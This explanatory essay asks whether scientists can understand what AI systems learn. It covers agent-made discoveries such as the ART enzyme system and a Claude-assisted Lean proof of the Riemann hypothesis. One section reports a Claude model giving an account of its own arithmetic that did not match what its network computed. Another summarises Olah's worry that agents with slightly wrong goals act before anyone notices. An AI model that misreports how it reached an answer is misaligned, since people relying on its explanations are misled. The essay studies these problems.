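In late November 2026, *MIT Technology Review* published an excerpt from a book by the reporter Grace Huckins about whether people can learn what networks have learned. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Mario Krenn expects computers to soon produce solutions in physics that no physicist can understand. He finds this unacceptable because he thinks the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he also expects that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces people can manage.

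Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the chess study, has turned from explaining networks to teaching people what the networks contain. She borrows from educational psychology the idea that people learn best just beyond what they can already do, which is a reason to start with experts. The article gives two reasons to doubt that the method will carry over to science: science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists also have to explain their methods to colleagues.

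For most sciences, the lack of puzzles may be a smaller problem than the lack of an easy way to check the answers. Delavari and colleagues made something close to puzzles from pairs of retinal photographs, and Ludwig and Mullainathan did the same with pairs of mugshots. In chess, AlphaZero plays better than any human, so a student can reasonably take its moves as correct. But a protein model's prediction about a mutation may be wrong, and students who learned to match it would learn its mistakes too. A set of puzzles for biologists would therefore need answers from laboratory measurements.

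Explaining an idea is harder to avoid in science than in chess. A grandmaster can win with an intuition that nobody else shares, but a biologist has to state an idea before other laboratories can test it.

### The case for settling for prediction

Some researchers think this demand for understanding is misplaced. The statistician Leo Breiman made the best-known case in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He complained that most statisticians assumed a simple formula for how nature produces the data, then drew conclusions about nature from the formula without checking how well it predicted. If the formula predicts badly, the conclusions may be wrong, however clear they are. In one of his examples, which involved predicting whether each of 155 hepatitis patients would live or die, logistic regression had an error rate of 17.4 per cent, compared with 12.3 per cent for a *random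 forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

In *Wired*, Chris Anderson went much further and claimed that "correlation is enough". His example was Google, which ranked web pages by counting links without knowing why one page was better than another.

More recently, *Direct Fit to Nature* (Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein, 2020) suggested that brains and neural networks both succeed by fitting enormous numbers of parameters to the world, without finding simple underlying rules. If so, scientists who insist on a short explanation based on a few principles may be looking for something that doesn't exist.

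A counting argument gives this view some support. There are 2<sup>n</sup> possible strings of n zeros and ones, but fewer than 2<sup>n−9</sup> descriptions that are at least 10 digits shorter. So fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by even 10 digits, and nearly all possible data have no short description. Data about nature are certainly not chosen at random from these strings, because if they were, no model could pass a held-out test. But a pattern can be regular enough to predict and still need a million numbers to describe.

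Prediction is often all anyone needs, as when a chemist is choosing which compounds to test. Readers of Georgescu's essay raised a related objection, asking why scientists must be the ones to make a discovery intelligible if another layer of AI tools could put it to good use.

Breiman's argument is stronger than Anderson's. Breiman wanted accurate models because he thought they would give better information about nature, and he examined his random forest to see which measurements mattered. His view is compatible with everything a scientist might want from a learned model. Anderson's claim fails when someone wants to act on a prediction. HDL cholesterol predicts heart attacks well, but raising it didn't prevent them. A defender could reply that a model trained on enough experiments would also predict the results of acting. That would answer the objection about causes, but only for actions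 similar to those in the training data.

Whether a phenomenon is too complex to explain depends on the question. There may be no short explanation of why one patient's retina looks as it does, just as there is none for the exact shape of one cloud. Meteorologists can still explain why clouds form when moist air rises and cools. People who conclude that a subject is too complex to explain have often looked only for a detailed explanation, though there is no guarantee that a useful rough one always exists.

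### Illusions of understanding

Messeri and Crockett think it matters a great deal whether scientists misjudge how well they understand a model, even if the model predicts well. They describe three illusions that AI tools can encourage. Scientists may believe they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tools. They may also believe the tools are neutral, although the tools reflect their data and their makers.

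People overestimate their own understanding even when no AI is involved. In a series of experiments, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, and the ratings fell once people had to write out how the devices worked. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for the same effect with learned models in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* They gave people without technical training Shapley-style attributions for a model's individual predictions. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested them on it. This is fairly direct evidence that an attribution can seem to explain more than it does, though specialists might do better.

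The single-cell models show how a good score can mislead a whole field. GEARS predicted gene expression almost perfectly but was poor at predicting how expression changes when biologists switch off a gene. Anyone who saw only the first result could reasonably have thought the model had captured how genes regulate one another.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide large-scale evidence on the range of hypotheses too, drawn from some 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but the range of topics they studied as a group was about 5 per cent narrower. AI may not have caused all of the narrowing, because fields with plenty of data may attract both AI and crowds of researchers. The narrowing would involve an illusion only if the scientists hadn't noticed it, and a count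 of papers can't show whether they had.

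## Judging explanations that AI systems propose themselves

Comparing machine learning to a microscope implies that a person does the explaining, but AI agents now do part of that work. An agent is a language model that plans a task, runs programs and searches databases. It can also write code to operate robots, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*. Some agents read the literature, state hypotheses and write proofs, so scientists increasingly receive a finished explanation and must decide whether to believe it.

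### Olah's microscopes and the agents built since

Olah proposed microscopes as an alternative to such agents. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, he complained that safety researchers had accepted agents as inevitable, despite their dangers, because agents looked like the shortest path to powerful AI. An agent with a slightly wrong goal can do harm before anyone notices, whereas a microscope leaves every action to people. His proposal also allowed a program to act on the findings automatically, which would remove much of this protection.

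Olah agreed that microscopes would probably lose to agents, because someone has to stop and interpret a microscope's output, while an agent can go straight to the next step. He thought microscopes might survive if researchers came to value understanding above benchmark scores, or if the leading group of developers were far enough ahead to use a slower method. He also expected networks' concepts to become clearer until the networks reached about human level, and then to become alien, which would make microscopes hardest to use on the networks researchers could learn the most from.

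His doubt about competition was justified. Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which now sells agents, as its main rivals do. Inspection continues on a smaller scale, as in the work on AlphaZero and protein models. Anthropic combined the two approaches in 2026, when its agents found a pattern in viral DNA and its researchers then looked inside the model to see what had responded to it.

### The enzyme system

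Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the discovery on 23 September. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Biologists usually search for new ones with programs that sort genes by a fixed list of features. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that these programs miss unusual features that aren't on the list. Experts therefore still look through the results themselves, but the databases have grown too large to review this way.

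Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes how AI agents received a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open further tasks. They ran without human input for 21.5 hours, across 949 sessions. They recovered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

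An agent made the find during a side investigation. It was reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme in a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and reported that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". According to Constantin, it then counted the repeats, checked whether any known system had the same layout, and searched for earlier publications before reporting the find. Yoon and colleagues attribute this behaviour to particular signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

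Anthropic calls the system ART. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 copies of a unit about 200 letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, in which an array stores short guides that direct a protein to its target, but ART has none of the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR.

| Work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the type of enzyme and writing the brief | People |
| Collecting the enzymes and scoring possible partners | Agents |
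| Noticing the repeats and searching the literature | Agents |
| Reviewing the reports | People |
| Testing the array in the laboratory | People |
| Finding out what the system does | Nobody yet |

In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, these RNAs made up to 8 per cent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus is unlikely to make so much of something useless. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on these RNAs.

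This is good evidence that the pattern is real, that it is in the viruses, and that people can describe it. Anyone can check the agent's claim by looking up the sequences and counting the repeats. What the array causes, and how, is still unknown.

### Whether an AI made the discovery

Lucas Harrington, a biologist, wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. *MIT Technology Review* took a similar view, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). It accepted that cutting 200,000 candidates down to a few is legitimate scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot, but objected that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than as tools like microscopes.

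The history of CRISPR supports both sides. Japanese researchers reported its odd repeats in 1987. That observation had to come first, but it didn't explain what the repeats were for, and biologists did not show experimentally that the system protects bacteria from viruses until 2007.

Other biologists disagreed about how much the agents had contributed. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) collects their comments. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. Finkelstein and Anthropic could both be right, because choosing a promising family of enzymes takes expertise even if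 the instruction is one sentence long.

Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports a more serious challenge from Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen, who had studied the enzyme system for four years. He says his unpublished doctoral work describes essentially the same finding. He had used Claude extensively and kept drafts and analyses in a private account, and he wondered whether Anthropic's AI system had learned from them. Anthropic denies that it did. Mestre says he can't prove it and doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

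If Mestre is right about his own work, the pattern is real, whether it has independent support or the two findings share a source. The dispute matters more for what the case shows about AI, because finding a pattern in raw DNA is different from recognizing one that the model has, in effect, already read about. The report of Claude's internal signals is some evidence that it found the pattern in the DNA, since the signals show the model responding to repeats in the sequence itself. But a model could respond to the repeats and also have had a hint about which ones were worth reporting.

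Philosophers disagree about whether discovery requires a mind. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman argue that discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in what is known, and that an AI system can do this. They reject the view that a discoverer must have capacities such as general understanding or awareness of its own reasoning. On their account, the agents may well have discovered the repeats. That wouldn't mean the agents explained the repeats, and nobody has claimed that they did.

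### Hypotheses ranked by surprise

AutoDiscovery, an agent from the research institute Ai2, goes a step further. It analyses a dataset, proposes hypotheses, tests them on the data and ranks the results by *Bayesian surprise*, which measures how far the data moved the model's expectations. If the model gives a hypothesis a probability of p before the test and q after it, a standard formula is

surprise = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

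A hypothesis whose probability rises from 10 to 90 per cent scores 1.76, while one that rises from 80 to 90 per cent scores 0.04. The ranking therefore favours results to which the model had assigned a low probability, and a faulty sensor can produce those as easily as a new phenomenon can.

In spring 2026, ten teams of students at the University of Washington tried it on materials science and related problems. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes four of the projects:

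- In data on lithium batteries, AutoDiscovery found that the routine tests of a battery's health may themselves speed up its ageing. This was a correlation, and the students' result did not show that the tests caused the wear.
- In six million simulations of polymers, it found an exception to an old rule about which atoms give the largest disagreement between two ways of estimating charge. The students traced the rule to its original paper and found no published explanation for the exception.
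- For proteins that switch on under light, it proposed that a light-sensitive segment works best when a few strong contacts hold it in place, and not many weak ones. This agreed with every design the team had tested in the laboratory. It also matched a long-established principle of how proteins bind.
- For 24,000 simulated nuclear reactors, about half of its hypotheses were illogical and none was worth pursuing. On measurements from real reactor experiments, it produced about 15 leads that might be.

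The reactor team blamed the simulated data, because AutoDiscovery measures surprise against expectations about real measurements. Simulation can't be the whole explanation, since the polymer data were simulated too.

The students concluded that AutoDiscovery was most useful for suggesting ideas they might not have thought to test, and that judging those ideas required more expertise from them. Ai2 built the tool and selected the four projects, so the projects may not be typical, although Ai2 included a clear failure. The class had no comparison group searching the same data without the tool, so it is unclear how many of the leads the students would have found anyway.

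### Explanations in the form of a simulator

Jakob Macke's group at the University of Tübingen gives the AI a narrower task. Scientists write down a mechanism as a simulator, such as equations for the currents in a nerve cell, but leave some quantities unknown. A neural network then works out which values fit a real recording. Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) set out the method in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*:

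1. Draw values for the unknown quantities θ from a plausible range.
2. Run the simulator to produce an artificial recording x.
3. Repeat this many times, and train a network on the pairs to estimate P(θ | x), the probability of each θ given a recording.
4. Give the network the real recording.

The method gives a range of possible mechanisms, which guards against accepting the first one that fits. When researchers applied it to a small circuit in the crab's digestive system, they found that very different settings could produce almost the same rhythm.

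Schröder and Macke (2024), in *Simultaneous identification of models and parameters of scientific simulators*, use the network to choose the parts of the simulator as well. Suppose a cell might use a current of type A or type B, and researchers simulate each one 500 times. If 60 of the A runs and 20 of the B runs resemble the real recording, A has a probability of 60/80, or 75 per cent. The network learns to make such estimates without needing simulations that closely match the recording. But it divides the probability only among the parts that people supplied, so if the cell uses a third current, the network may still assign a high probability to A or B.

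Macke's group has also built models whose structure comes from anatomy. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the fruit fly's visual system. They estimated the unknown properties of the cells and connections by training the network to detect motion, without using any recordings of real neurons. Its predictions of individual cells' activity agreed with measurements from 26 studies.

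These models are easier to test than a network fitted to retinal photographs, because each unit stands for a known type of cell. Biologists can silence a cell type in the model, note what changes, and then silence the same type in a living fly. People still supply the terms of the explanation, which is the main difference from an agent that writes its own explanations.

### A system's account of its own answer

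An agent that predicts an experiment's result can usually also give a reason for its prediction, but that reason may be unrelated to the computation that produced the prediction.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum's rough size, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. That method correctly explains why 36 + 59 = 95, but the network had not used it.

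This is unsurprising, because such models are fitted to text in which people explain addition, and nothing in that text describes the network's own operations. People have a similar weakness. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when asked for a reason.

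Scientists may trust an AI system's explanation because its predictions succeed, even when the explanation played no part in producing them. Suppose an agent predicts that a compound will kill bacteria and says it will do so by blocking a certain protein, but the agent actually based its prediction on the compound's resemblance to a known antibiotic. If the bacteria die, that is very little evidence for the stated mechanism, because the resemblance alone would have led to the same prediction. Biologists could test the mechanism by checking whether resistant bacteria have mutations in that protein, as Stokes and colleagues did for enterololin.

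Another test is to give people who haven't seen the data the written explanation, but not the agent, and ask them to predict new cases. If they predict no better than they did before reading it, the agent's accuracy came from something the explanation leaves out.

Researchers who want to predict when the agent will fail need to know whether the account is faithful to what the network computes, so they have to look inside the network. Faithfulness doesn't matter for learning how the compound works, because researchers can test the stated mechanism without knowing what the agent computed.

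### A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics a computer can check an explanation's every step, so it is possible to see what is left once correctness is settled. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers. The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½. These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

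In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step. A reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true needs to check only that the definitions and the final statement express it correctly. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports checks that confirmed that version too. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function.

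Mathematicians gained a great deal from this without reading the proof, because they had already worked out what would follow if the hypothesis were true. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that it implies a tight limit on the number of primes up to x, written π(x). For every x from 2,657 upwards,

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π

where li(x) is a standard estimate that comes from integrating 1/ln t. For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is 78,628 and the guaranteed error is below 550. The true count is 78,498, an error of 130. Anyone could check a million by counting, but the guarantee now holds for numbers far beyond any count. The generalised hypothesis likewise turns a fast test for prime numbers, which Gary Miller devised in the 1970s, into one with a proven guarantee.

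None of this explains why the zeros lie where they do. Two months earlier, 25 Fields Medal winners had warned about this gap in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but wrote that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They argued that treating famous problems as benchmarks harms mathematics. Alpöge's own account lends some support to their worry. He had guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

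The shorter version is more practical to study. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading 17 million lines would take about 16 years, and reading 76,000 would take less than four weeks. But a reader could verify every line of even the shorter version without seeing the idea that connects them.

A better test uses a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936. It has much the same symmetry as the zeta function, but some of its zeros are off the line. Any correct proof must therefore use a property of the zeta function that this function lacks. A mathematician who understands the proof should be able to say which step fails for the Davenport–Heilbronn function, and roughly why, without running Lean. This test applies de Regt and Dieks's criterion to a proof, and it is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

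### Testing a stated explanation

Outside mathematics, no program can confirm that an explanation is correct. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biology, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* observes that most discoveries made with AI have come in areas where checking is fast.

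The best available test of an explanation is whether it predicts the result of an intervention nobody has tried. For example, the existing records behind the battery result fit two explanations. The health tests may wear the batteries out, or engineers may test a battery more often when it already seems weak. To separate these explanations, engineers could take new batteries and randomly choose which ones to test often and which to test rarely. The first explanation predicts that the frequently tested batteries will age faster, and the second predicts no difference.

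Successful predictions are weaker evidence for an explanation when the agent has proposed many others. Suppose an explanation predicts the direction of 20 experimental results, and 15 of the predictions are right. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 15 right about 2 per cent of the time. If the agent proposed 50 worthless explanations and the laboratory tested them all in this way, on average about one would do that well by chance. Researchers should therefore report how many explanations they tested, and test the best one again on new experiments.

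The experiments also have to be new to the agent. Language models are trained on much of the published literature, and Mestre's complaint shows how hard it can be to establish what else a model has had access to. If an agent "predicts" a result that was already in a thesis or a preprint, this shows only that it can look up the result or reproduce it from training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the agent's predictions before they run the experiment.

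People who hold that AI systems already explain phenomena can point to successes under this standard. Yoon and colleagues cite multi-agent systems that came up with hypotheses about mechanisms, which laboratory experiments then confirmed. When a human theorist proposes a mechanism and a colleague confirms it, nobody denies that the theorist explained the phenomenon, and it would be odd to deny it only because the theorist was a program.

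The opposing view is that the systems assemble candidate explanations and people turn some of them into knowledge. This fits AutoDiscovery and ART well. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, whom Recul quotes, accepts that agents now use their own judgement about what matters in data, but says most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge". Zitnik adds that the cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. An agent that reliably completed that cycle and applied the resulting idea to new phenomena would come close to what Krenn and colleagues call an agent of understanding.

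The first view seems right about individual explanations, which can be good or bad whoever wrote them. The second better describes most of the work in late 2026, because agents can write hypotheses much faster than laboratories can test them.

ART is at that stage now. Its resemblance to CRISPR suggests that the short RNAs guide the enzyme to particular targets. If so, disabling the enzyme should stop whatever the system does, even though the phage still makes the RNAs. Rewriting one unit of the array should also change one target without affecting the others. If biologists rewrite the units and the targets stay the same, ART resembles CRISPR only in its layout.
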